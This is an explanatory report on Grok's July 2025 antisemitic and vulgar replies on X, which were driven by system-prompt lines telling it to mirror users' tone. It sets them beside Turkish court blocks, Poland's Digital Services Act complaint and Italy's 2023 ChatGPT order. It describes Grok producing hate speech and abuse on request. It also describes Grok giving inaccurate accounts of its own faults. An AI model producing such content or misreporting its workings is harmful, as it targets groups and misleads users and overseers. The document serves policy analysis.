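# Türkiye's restrictions on Grok compared with Polish and Italian action on AI chatbots

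## What Grok posted in July 2025, and why

Grok is an AI chatbot that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers on the social network X and through its own app and website. In early July 2025 it published replies that praised Adolf Hitler, cursed Polish politicians and insulted Türkiye's president. Türkiye and Poland reacted almost at once. An Ankara court blocked about 50 of Grok's posts on 9 July, as Global Voices reported in *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), and Poland's digitisation minister announced a complaint to the European Commission. Italy had acted against OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023 under data protection law. Türkiye acted against published posts, Poland against the way xAI runs Grok, and Italy against OpenAI's handling of personal data. How far these actions were control of speech depends partly on what Grok published, what users had asked it for, and what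 had gone wrong at xAI.

### How the Grok account works

Grok is the name of a language model (a trained system that generates text), the app and website where people chat with it privately, and an X account, @grok, that answers in public. When someone tags the account in a post, the model receives the thread and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that xAI writes and that take precedence over the user's requests. The account then posts the model's reply publicly in the thread. The app and the account have separate instructions. The company's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, now under the name SpaceXAI, has prompts for both the "Grok chat assistant" and the "bot on X".

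A court that blocks the account therefore leaves the app running, and xAI can change how the account behaves without modifying the model. The second point matters for July 2025 because retraining a model takes time, whereas a system prompt is ordinary prose. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) notes that a developer can alter the prompt instantly with a text edit.

By July 2025, the Grok account had been answering in threads for only four months. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges between the account's launch on 7 March 2025 and 28 May. Nearly 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, and slightly more than half were in languages other than English. Most people wanted information or a fact-check. The account typically answered in under three minutes, and the median reply got 44 views. So although Grok's replies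 are public, few people see an ordinary one unless other users spread it.

### The changes of 4 to 8 July

On Friday 4 July Musk, who had been complaining that Grok was "parroting legacy media", announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. At 7:01 PM Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, xAI added lines to its published system prompt, according to The Verge's article *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. One told the model to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another said that a response should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. The Verge rightly cautioned that xAI might also have made unpublished changes.

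According to xAI's later account, a second change, to the code that feeds the Grok account, began attaching a set of old, discarded instructions to the model's input at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July. This continued for 16 hours, until xAI switched off the account's replies on the afternoon of Tuesday 8 July. Nobody outside the company knew about this change until xAI described it late on Friday 11 July. From 8 to 10 July, newspapers could point only to Musk's announcement and the published prompt, and most of them treated the two as a single "update".

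### What the account posted

The antisemitic replies started before the worst day. An exchange about why films are hard to enjoy "once you know" took place on Saturday 5 July, according to Fast Company (2025). Asked what there was to know, Grok listed "anti-white stereotypes, forced diversity, or historical revisionism". A user then asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and injected these themes. The reply, quoted in The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*, began "Yes, Jewish executives". The question was leading, but the account had handled the same theme differently in June, when it posted that claims of "Jewish control" are antisemitic, according to eWeek.

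On Tuesday 8 July the replies became much worse. Grok accused a user with a Jewish-sounding surname of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and added "that surname? Every damn time", according to Polskie Radio's *Musk pulls hateful X posts after AI chatbot lauds Hitler* (2025). The account, "Cindy Steinberg", was probably fake, Daily Dot reported. In other replies Grok declared that Hitler "would have called it out and crushed it", and called itself "MechaHitler". The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic", as quoted in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Musk explained on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That fits the Hollywood exchange better than the rest, since some of the Nazi references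 were unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

Most of Grok's Polish replies abused the prime minister, Donald Tusk. Notes from Poland, an English-language news site, recorded one that called Tusk a traitor who had "sold Poland to Germany and the EU", an accusation the opposition party Law and Justice regularly makes, and went on to sexual insults. It had more than 880,000 views before it disappeared. When a user asked Grok to tell the story of a crisis in Tusk's marriage in the 1980s in the style of a gangster film, the reply used obscenities about Tusk's wife. Grok also called Mateusz Morawiecki, a former Law and Justice prime minister, a "smartass in a suit". The Polish Press Agency's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* lists the party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, and Pope John Paul II among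 the other subjects of offensive posts.

Polskie Radio noted that Grok's replies about Tusk answered provocative questions. When someone asked neutrally, Grok attributed the word "traitor" to a "right-wing media narrative" and described both sides as hypocritical.

In Türkiye, according to the news site Bianet, users began asking Grok for profanity about political leaders, other public figures and social media personalities, including President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Grok complied, and also used vulgar language about the targets' mothers and wives. Daily Sabah (2025) reports that Erdoğan's late mother was among those insulted and that the vulgarities came in answers to users' questions. Ankara's chief prosecutor, in a statement quoted by Bianet, also named the Prophet Muhammad as a target. Bianet described the replies without reproducing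 them, and hardly any of the requests are known word for word, so there is less to examine than in the Polish case.

### Did one update cause all three?

xAI's explanation is fairly specific. Its engineers removed and restored parts of the discarded instructions to see which ones produced the bad replies, and they settled on three lines. One told the model that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its answer, and the last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. With these in place, xAI said, the model put matching the earlier posts in a thread ahead of answering responsibly or refusing, and it reinforced whatever leaning a user had already shown, hate speech included. The company also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language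 model.

xAI's account is the best evidence available, but xAI was the party at fault, and outsiders could not check all of its claims. The software developer Simon Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find the line about offending people who are politically correct. This was one of the instructions xAI blamed, but the public had never seen it, even though xAI had advertised its openness about prompts.

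xAI did not mention Poland or Türkiye in its explanation. The link to the Turkish and Polish replies rests on timing and on how well the mechanism fits. The timing is good. The 16 hours ran from 8 AM on 8 July to shortly after midnight in Warsaw, and from 9 AM to shortly after 1 AM in Istanbul. Anadolu, Türkiye's state news agency, reported that Grok began answering many users with profanity "on Tuesday in particular", in a story that ran as Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye launches investigation into offensive posts by Grok AI* (2025). The Polish headlines collected on the OECD's page *Grok AI Update Causes Offensive and Harmful Outputs on X Platform* (2025) also begin on 8 July. The fit is good as well. An instruction to copy the tone and language of a post would turn a crude question in Turkish into a crude answer in Turkish, and it would explain why a neutral question about Tusk drew a neutral reply.

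The 16-hour fault cannot explain all of the antisemitic replies, because the Hollywood exchange came two days before the faulty code went live. It also came a day before the new lines appeared in the published prompt. xAI may already have been running the new prompt before publishing it, or Musk's Friday announcement may have referred to some other change. Or the reply may simply have followed the premise of a loaded question, which could have happened at any time.

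Much of the press blamed the published line on politically incorrect claims. The weekend prompt may have made things worse on the Tuesday, but nobody has shown how much. Prompt edits of this kind do shift Grok's answers. The New York Times put the same questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt, and The Decoder reports that by 11 July xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them. But that test measured political slant, and a rightward slant is a poor explanation for obscenities about Atatürk or Morawiecki. xAI does not seem to have thought the line was the cause either. Neumann and colleagues found that xAI deleted it on 9 July and put back a close variant on 12 July, after the apology, telling the model that its response "can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated".

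Users' requests also partly explain what Grok posted. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) examined about a million posts from March to October 2025 and found toxic language in only 0.09% of Grok's replies. This language was seldom unprompted and usually appeared where a user had asked for a persona or set a hostile tone. The paper warns, however, that X may have removed the worst cases before the researchers could collect them. The gangster-film prompt was a request of this kind, and it might have produced something unpleasant in any week of that year. The change on 8 July was that Grok complied more readily and went further.

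Grok's own remarks about the episode are unreliable. xAI also uses the @grok account for company announcements, so its official apology appeared on the same account as the chatbot's replies about the scandal. After one post praising Hitler, Grok called it an error "from an earlier model iteration", a reply quoted in the Associated Press story *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. xAI's explanation contradicts that, because it located the fault outside the model. Grok told a Polish fact-checker that Musk's update had made it "more 'based' and right-wing", and newspapers quoted the line as if it were an admission. It told Global Voices that its creators were "likely in talks with X officials" about the Turkish order, which was a guess. A language model asked about its own workings produces a plausible answer from its instructions and whatever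 it has read, which that week included plenty of speculation.

The discarded instructions probably account for most of what Grok posted on 8 July in English, Polish and Turkish. xAI has said this about the English replies, and it is reasonable to infer it about the Polish and Turkish ones.

### What xAI did about it

xAI had posted a statement by 6:08 PM Pacific time on 8 July, while the replies were still spreading. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) covers the statement, in which xAI said it was removing posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", in other words a check between the model's output and publication. It did not say how the check worked or in which languages. For a time the account answered only with images. The deletions made events harder to reconstruct, because much of the record now consists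 of screenshots, often without the thread that would show what the user had asked.

In its apology of 11 July, xAI said that it had removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", and it promised to publish the account's new prompt. By then it had also released a new model, Grok 4. When asked for its surname, Grok 4, which had none, searched the web and answered "MechaHitler", by then a popular joke. xAI acknowledged this in a follow-up that Willison (2025) recorded on 15 July. The same day, xAI edited the account's prompt to remove the words "You're okay with vulgarity" and to tell the model to answer from its own analysis, without relying on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

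## Türkiye's orders against Grok's posts and account

The Ankara court blocked some of Grok's content on 9 July 2025, before xAI had explained what had gone wrong. Al-Monitor's *In first AI crackdown, Turkey blocks access to some Grok content* (2025) reported this correctly, but Dataconomy's *Türkiye blocks Grok nationwide over alleged insults* (2025) reported in its headline that the country had blocked the whole chatbot. Global Voices found Grok still accessible inside Türkiye after the order.

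### Posts, accounts and whole services

Turkish courts issue blocks that vary widely in scope. A post block lists particular posts and leaves the account and the service running. An account block covers everything an account has published and will publish. A service block cuts off an entire website or app, as happened to Wikipedia in April 2017. That block lasted two and a half years, according to *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651*, a chapter of the yearly report in which Türkiye's Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD) publishes the blocking orders recorded by its EngelliWeb project.

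Turkish courts have ordered blocks on Grok's posts several times and on its account once, in September 2025. X did not apply the account block. Nobody has reported that a block on the Grok service itself took effect.

Blocking anything less than all of X depends on X's cooperation. Traffic to X is encrypted, so an internet provider can see that a customer is connecting to the site but not which post the customer is reading. X can delete a post everywhere or withhold it in Türkiye, which hides it from users there but leaves it visible abroad.

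### The order of 9 July 2025

Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation into Grok's replies. The Ankara 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, a single-judge court that rules on blocking requests, ordered a block on 50 posts in decision 2025/8170. The Information and Communication Technologies Authority (BTK), which at that time passed such orders to internet providers and platforms, carried out the decision. According to İFÖD, X deleted some of the posts and withheld the others in Türkiye.

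Some of those deletions might have happened anyway, because xAI was already removing inappropriate posts worldwide when the court ruled. It had also switched off the account's replies, so the order came too late to stop the abuse, but it could still block people in Türkiye from seeing the posts xAI had left online.

Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, the transport and infrastructure minister, told the broadcaster NTV that Türkiye had not yet imposed a total ban on Grok but would if necessary, and that officials would discuss the matter with X. The New Arab's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan* reports the remark, which is good evidence against headlines that called the ban "nationwide", since a minister had no reason to threaten a ban already in force.

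Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*, published that September, mentions a July order banning Grok that nobody carried out, and treats it as separate from the ruling on the 50 posts. İFÖD's chapter lists no such order, and Uraloğlu's statement contradicts it, at least for 9 July. Bianet may have mistaken the order blocking the posts for a ban on Grok itself.

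### The suspected crimes and the blocking power

The prosecutor was investigating three suspected offences: insulting the president, insulting Atatürk and denigrating religious values. The penalty can reach four years in prison, according to The New Arab. Antisemitism was not among the reported grounds, although news coverage almost everywhere else that day focused on Grok's praise of Hitler.

A court can block posts without the defendant and trial that a conviction requires. When software has written the insult, it is not obvious who the defendant should be. The court used Article 8/A of Internet Law No. 5651, which lets a judge order "publications on the Internet" blocked or removed to protect life, safety and property, national security and public order, or public health, or to prevent crime. The wording does not distinguish between human and machine authors, so Türkiye did not need a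 law on AI to act against Grok. Although prosecutors suspected crimes, the ruling cited national security and public order, Bianet reports.

Article 8/A offers two procedures. In the ordinary one, a judge rules first. In the urgent one, as İFÖD describes it, the Presidency or a ministry asks the head of BTK to act, and the head of BTK may order the block without first going to a judge. Providers and platforms then have four hours to comply. BTK must submit the measure to a criminal judgeship of peace within 24 hours, and the judge has 48 hours to rule on it. According to reports of 9 July, the court ruled first and BTK acted afterwards, which suggests the ordinary procedure.

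Under either procedure the block should cover only the page or section where the violation occurred. A court may block a whole site if a narrower block is technically impossible or would not stop the violation. This exception gives the authorities leverage over a platform that does not cooperate. In February 2025 an Ankara court threatened to block the social network Bluesky completely because it had not complied with orders against opposition accounts.

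*From exception to rule*, Korkut's analysis for the press freedom monitor Expression Interrupted, reports that the judges mostly decide quickly and on the file alone, without hearing the publisher. Another criminal judgeship of peace hears any appeal. No official figures on appeal outcomes exist, but Korkut estimates from long experience in the field that about one in ten appeals succeeds.

The outcome of the criminal investigation is unclear. Anadolu Agency's dossier *GROK MERCEK ALTINDA* (2026) ("Grok under scrutiny") mentions the investigation but not its outcome. The state news agency dated the dossier August 2026 but assembled it from July 2025 reports.

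### The account blocks of September 2025

On 11 September 2025, EngelliWeb reported that a court had ordered a block on the @grok account itself, again on grounds of national security and public order. IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* noted that nobody knew which court had issued the order. İFÖD had not identified the decision by the time it published its report covering 2025, so the court's reasoning is also unknown. In the same month, another unidentified decision targeted Ask Perplexity, the X account of an AI service that competes with Grok.

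X did not apply either order. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye blocks access to Grok’s X account over national security concerns* reported that internet providers had received the decision on Grok, but the account was still accessible from Türkiye on 12 September. That headline, like Dataconomy's in July, implied that an order had been carried out. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) reported that the order was still unenforced nearly a year later.

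As written, this measure was much more restrictive than the July order. It would have hidden all of the account's past and future replies from people in Türkiye, including answers to ordinary fact-check requests. They could still have used the chatbot built into X, but they would no longer have seen Grok's answers in public threads.

X has not explained why it took no action against the two accounts, and its inaction is unusual. İFÖD's *Digital Lockdown* (Akdeniz and Güven, 2026) says that X applies Article 8/A decisions swiftly and does not pass them on to the affected users. *From newspaper seizures to website shutdowns* (Yılmaz) reports that 90 percent of the 1,270 X accounts targeted by Turkish orders in September 2026 became inaccessible from Türkiye. Musk's control of both X and xAI could explain the treatment of Grok, but not why X was equally lenient with Perplexity. İFÖD's chapter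 also records no threat against X over the Grok account like the one Bluesky received.

### Twelve other posts

Expression Interrupted separately counted at least 12 Grok posts that Turkish courts blocked on national security and public order grounds between February 2025 and August 2026, in four cases that Stockholm Center for Freedom summarises. The count does not include the 50 posts of July 2025.

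| Date of block | Grok posts | What the posts were about |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 | Claims that a relative of Zafer Tarıkdaroğlu, deputy minister of family and social services, got a civil service post without taking the required exam |
| December 2025 | 3 | Alleged stock market manipulation involving Batuhan Mumcu, deputy minister of culture and tourism |
| March 2026 | 3 | Allegations about an academic appointment at Recep Tayyip Erdoğan University's pharmacy faculty |
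| August 2026 | 2 | Alleged fake diplomas at a university linked to the wife of Levent Uysal, a lawmaker from a party allied with Erdoğan's |

Unlike the July posts, these concern alleged favouritism and fraud by people in or near power, which newspapers were also covering. The December order, for example, came from an Istanbul court and covered 177 news reports and social media posts about Mumcu, Mumcu's wife and a conglomerate she co-owns. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court* lists posts by an opposition lawmaker and a journalist among the targets, along with a news site's entire domain. Grok repeats what is in the news when people ask it, so a court that wants to remove a story also has to remove Grok's answers.

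The February 2025 case also casts doubt on whether the July order was the first time Türkiye blocked something Grok wrote. Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor at Istanbul Bilgi University and a founder of İFÖD, wrote on 9 July that Türkiye had "become the first country to impose censorship on Grok", and much of the press called the July order the country's first against AI content. If Expression Interrupted's date is right, Turkish courts had blocked Grok posts five months earlier. However, Bobek and colleagues put the launch of the Grok account on 7 March 2025. Some posts may have predated the launch, or the February date may be wrong. The July order still seems to have been the first aimed at Grok in particular, and it came with Türkiye's first criminal investigation of a chatbot's replies.

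### How large a part of Turkish blocking this is

The orders against Grok came during a very steep rise in the use of Article 8/A. İFÖD gives these figures:

| Under Article 8/A | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 71 | 179 |
| Blocked X posts | 285 | 1,592 |
| Blocked X accounts | 20 | 995 |
| Blocked news items | 127 | 2,118 |

The 50 Grok posts from July make up about 3 percent of the X posts blocked in 2025. İFÖD, which campaigns against these blocks, counts only the decisions it has found, so the true numbers are probably higher.

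İFÖD attributes the rise to a political cause and a legal one. In March 2025 police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and an opposition presidential candidate, and courts blocked student groups, women's organisations and journalists during the protests that followed. The legal cause bears directly on the 12 posts. Until 2024, officials who wanted to suppress an embarrassing story usually relied on Article 9 of the same law, which protected personality rights, roughly a person's reputation and private life. The Constitutional Court annulled Article 9 in October 2023, partly because the affected publisher had no hearing and a block could last indefinitely. Officials then brought the same complaints under Article 8/A, which is how a story about a skipped civil service exam can be treated as a matter of national security. Korkut estimates that Article 8/A is now the basis for nine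 in ten blocking decisions.

### The Constitutional Court's objections

Turkish authorities said the July order was meant to protect public order. The government defends its insult laws as protecting the dignity of the president's office. It cites public safety for the much larger number of account blocks in 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026).

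Türkiye's Constitutional Court has long been sceptical of such reasons. Since a 2019 judgment on the newspaper BirGün, it has held that Article 8/A is an exceptional measure for content that is unlawful at first sight and plainly threatens public order. Under that case law, a judge must show how the content would cause the danger and why the block is proportionate. The court went further in its Artı Media judgment of September 2023, describing an "established practice of misuse". It found that Article 8/A lacked basic safeguards against arbitrary use and that the violation of free expression stemmed from the provision itself. It asked parliament to rewrite the article, but parliament did not, and the courts applied it more widely in 2025 than ever before.

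The July order might pass part of this test. Obscene abuse of the president is a crime in Türkiye, and a judge can recognise it without much inquiry. İFÖD calls the posts "satirical and critical", but that description is too favourable for vulgar remarks about people's mothers and wives. The danger to public order is harder to see, because the account had stopped producing such replies before the court ruled. The prosecutor could also have pursued the insults without any block.

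Restricting the 12 other posts is much harder to justify. A judge cannot tell at first sight whether a deputy minister's relative skipped an exam, and if the claim is true, the public has good reason to know it.

According to İFÖD, none of the 1,388 Article 8/A decisions it identified from 2020 to 2025, including the one on the 50 Grok posts, applied the Constitutional Court's test. Most of the texts İFÖD obtained copy the words of the statute without connecting them to the content. Judges can apply Article 8/A carefully as it stands, and İFÖD credits a few decisions with real reasoning. One of these, from September 2025, explained how footage of a stabbing could harm children.

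### Changes in 2026

The Cybersecurity Directorate, an agency attached to the Presidency, now handles these orders instead of BTK. Law No. 7590, in force since 31 July 2026, transferred BTK's powers under the Internet Law to the Directorate, according to *BTK’nın internet yetkileri SGB’ye geçti* (Küstür, 2026). The Directorate was using these powers by October, when X withheld a Kurdish news agency's account after a notice from the Directorate, according to Bianet's *Sansür tam gaz* (2026). The body that passes blocking orders to platforms is now closer to the president, whom the July 2025 order was partly meant to protect.

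The number of X accounts targeted has grown again. Bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026) gives İFÖD's latest count of at least 4,947 accounts from September to November 2026. That count includes orders under Article 8, which covers offences such as illegal gambling and obscenity, so it is not directly comparable with the 995 accounts of 2025. The three-month count still exceeds İFÖD's total for Article 8/A over the previous eleven years.

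Another change affects who can use the Grok account. Since 1 November 2026, anyone opening a new social media account in Türkiye has had to prove their age through the state's online portal, and children under 15 cannot open one. Existing users have until 31 March 2027 to prove their age. People need an X account to tag Grok, so the rule applies to its Turkish users. The rule concerns users' ages and identities and does not restrict what Grok may answer.

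The most recent known order against Grok's posts dates from August 2026 and concerns fake diplomas. New orders have become harder to learn about. Courts do not announce them, and EngelliWeb, which made the September 2025 block on Grok's account public, has had its own X account blocked in Türkiye. X also withheld İFÖD's account on 5 October 2026. İFÖD's *Sansür Dalgası Ekim’de de Sürdü* (2026) reports that the courts rejected its objection to the EngelliWeb decision, and that it had not received the decision about its own account. On 7 October, journalists, academics and others whose accounts courts had blocked gathered outside the Constitutional Court and asked it to suspend and annul the blocking rules, as Bianet's *AYM önünde “sansüre hayır” çağrısı* (2026) reported.

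## Regulating the system or its data: Poland's complaint and Italy's order

A Turkish blocking order lists the posts or accounts it covers. Under European Union law, a regulator can act against a chatbot without such a list. It can require the operator to find and reduce the risks its system creates, while largely leaving the method to the operator. It can also restrict the operator's use of personal data, including the messages people type and any information about them in the model's training text. In July 2025, Poland asked the European Commission to act on Grok's risks. In March 2023, Italy restricted OpenAI's use of personal data, and ChatGPT was then unavailable there for about four weeks.

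### Poland's letter

On 9 July 2025, the day of the Ankara court's order, Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology. He asked for an investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. He also asked for "all necessary measures to prevent further abuses" of citizens' fundamental rights, as quoted in Stieffatre's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*.

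The complaint covered the abuse of Polish politicians as well as the antisemitism. Gawkowski described "erratic replies full of swear words", many of them defamatory, according to heise online's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok*. *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe* (Tar, 2025) adds that the letter cited systemic risks to fundamental rights. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, and Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs later told parliament that it had wanted that case extended to Grok. It had also asked the Commission what stage the case had reached, but none of these requests concerned removing particular posts.

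Gawkowski wrote that there was "good reason to believe" the harm arose "by design", and pointed to the published instruction about politically incorrect claims. That was a fair reading of the public evidence available on 9 July. xAI later blamed old instructions that a code change had restored by mistake, which complicates that reading. The legal case does not depend on which account is right, because the DSA covers risks from how a service functions as well as from its design.

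In a radio interview the same day, Minister Gawkowski said that freedom of speech belongs to humans. He also said that Poland would seek a fine, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland to seek EU action against Musk* (2025), and that it could block X altogether, according to UNN's *Poland wants the EU to fine Elon Musk's xAI after obscene comments*. A block would have been far more drastic than the Turkish order against 50 posts. Poland did not carry out the threat, and Gawkowski was still posting on X in January 2026.

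### What the DSA requires

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms such as X that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. According to PPC Land, Article 34 requires these platforms to identify and assess the systemic risks that stem from their service and related systems, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Before launching a feature that could critically change their risks, they must also carry out a separate assessment and send it to the Commission.

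Reducing risk on the Grok account could mean testing a new system prompt before release or checking replies before they appear on X. Neither step requires a regulator to decide in advance which sentences Grok may write.

The Commission enforces these duties, so Poland could complain but not rule on the complaint. A fine can reach 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, depending on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). If the Commission held Musk personally liable, it could also count the revenue of his other companies. Kroet (2025) noted in *EU Commission talking to X about Grok’s antisemitic comments* that nobody yet knew whether it would.

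The DSA applies to speech because the risks a platform must assess include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. Other laws, mostly national ones, determine which content is illegal. Holocaust denial is a crime in many EU countries, so antisemitic replies fall fairly easily under the DSA. Calling Donald Tusk a traitor is ordinary political abuse when a person does it, and a regulator who treated it as a systemic risk would be pushing X to filter political opinion, even though freedom of expression is one of the rights X must protect.

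Margrethe Vestager, a former commissioner, and two co-authors argued in January 2026 that risk assessment concerns the design of platforms, not individual pieces of content, PPC Land reports. That describes the legal duty well, but changing a chatbot's design often means changing what it will write, and a filter can stop far more replies than an order against 50 posts.

### What the Commission did about Grok

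The Commission replied quickly but committed to little. On 10 July 2025 its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the letter had arrived and said that X had to assess Grok's risks because Grok was part of X. Kolodny reports in *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts* that on the following Monday the Commission called in xAI's representatives for a technical meeting the next day.

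On 19 September the Commission sent X a formal request for information about Grok, including questions about the antisemitic posts of mid-2025, according to the Commission press release that IT-Online republished. The request is the clearest evidence that the Commission followed up on the July episode. Two months later the Commission was again in contact with X over hate speech, and Regnier called Grok's output "appalling" (Reuters, *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*, 2025).

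In January 2026, the European Commission received X's answers to an information request about Holocaust denial, according to CADE Project's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. By then, users had also been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it had produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, according to DW's *Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?* (2026). The Commission told X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

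On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment before doing so (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission named the harms as the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and damage to physical and mental well-being. It also extended its 2023 case to cover X's plan to have Grok's technology choose which posts users see.

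These proceedings could cover the July 2025 replies, since sexualised images are only an example of the illegal content at issue. But the Commission focused its public case on the images, mentioning the antisemitic posts only as background and the Polish insults not at all. According to PAP, Gawkowski said that the Commission had opened the case at Poland's request. Poland had asked for an investigation of Grok, but the Commission opened this one six months after the letter, during a scandal over images.

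The case was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) criticised X's compliance in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. None of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok, either as part of its service or as a related system. Vergnolle also cites internal documents indicating that two or three people worked on Grok's safety for most of 2025. If that is correct, the staffing level is directly relevant to the events of July, and no order against individual posts would have addressed it.

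Ten months without a decision is not unusual. The Commission opened a DSA case against Meta in April 2024 and did not announce preliminary findings on scam advertisements until December 2026. Until it decides the Grok case, it can demand documents, inspect X's premises and impose interim measures. It can also accept binding commitments from X instead of issuing a finding against the company.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not over Grok. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still challenging the fine at the EU's General Court, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's challenge, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in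 *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

### Italy's order of 30 March 2023

Italy's case began with a technical fault on 20 March 2023, when ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that names, email addresses and partial card details may also have been visible. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation, and on 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued order 112.

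The order imposed a temporary limitation on processing under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. OpenAI had to stop handling the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT while the investigation continued. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, set out the Garante's four grounds:

- OpenAI did not properly inform users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with that data.
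- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data and using it to train its models.
- ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13. Children could therefore receive answers unsuitable for their development.

OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy from ChatGPT. The Garante had not told internet providers to block it. OpenAI had little choice if it wanted to comply with the Garante's order, because a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type.

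### Was it urgent?

Stanzione issued the order alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases. The Garante's full board ratified it only on 8 April. On 4 April, five days after restricting ChatGPT, the Garante sent OpenAI its first questions about how the chatbot worked. Like a Turkish judge ruling on the file alone, the Garante acted before hearing from the company.

The reasons for urgency are also open to criticism. The leak prompted the investigation, but none of the four grounds concerned it. The problems the Garante named had existed since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Taking a month to question OpenAI first would have allowed the processing to continue, but Italian users would not have suddenly lost the service.

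The best defence of the procedure is that the Garante reconsidered quickly. Its board met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April and agreed terms for lifting the limitation six days later. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with forcing changes that OpenAI would not have made voluntarily. This is persuasive about the order's results, since OpenAI made most of the changes within a month, but it does not show that the president had to act before the board could meet.

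### The conditions and ChatGPT's return

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), or order 114, set nine conditions. The Garante would suspend the limitation if OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which fined OpenAI, includes the company's responses.

| The Garante's condition | What OpenAI reported doing |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on personal data | Published a privacy policy and help pages on training |
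| Let non-users object to the use of their data | Added a form for objections and deletion requests |
| Let people correct false information about themselves, or delete it if correction is impossible | Continued to research correction; accepted requests by email or form |
| Show the privacy notice before registration | Added links to the home, login and registration pages |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
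| Let users opt out of training | Added an opt-out form |
| Add an age gate that excludes minors by their stated age | Excluded under-13s; asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| Submit an age verification plan by 31 May and start it by 30 September | Proposed several methods, then chose the outside company Yoti |
| Run a media campaign, agreed with the Garante, by 15 May | Placed newspaper notices and gave an interview without first agreeing them |

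ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April 2023, although OpenAI had not fully met every condition. Its age gate admitted teenagers who said they had a parent's consent, whereas order 114 required it to keep out all minors for the time being. OpenAI also had no reliable way to correct false statements about people, but the Garante evidently considered a complaint form enough to end the emergency.

The media campaign caused the most friction. OpenAI bought space in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages, but the Garante considered these plans inadequate too.

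### The fine and its annulment

The investigation continued after ChatGPT's return. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. According to PPC Land (2026), the fine was based on findings that OpenAI had failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 leak, identify a legal basis for training, inform people properly, verify ages and carry out the campaign required in 2023.

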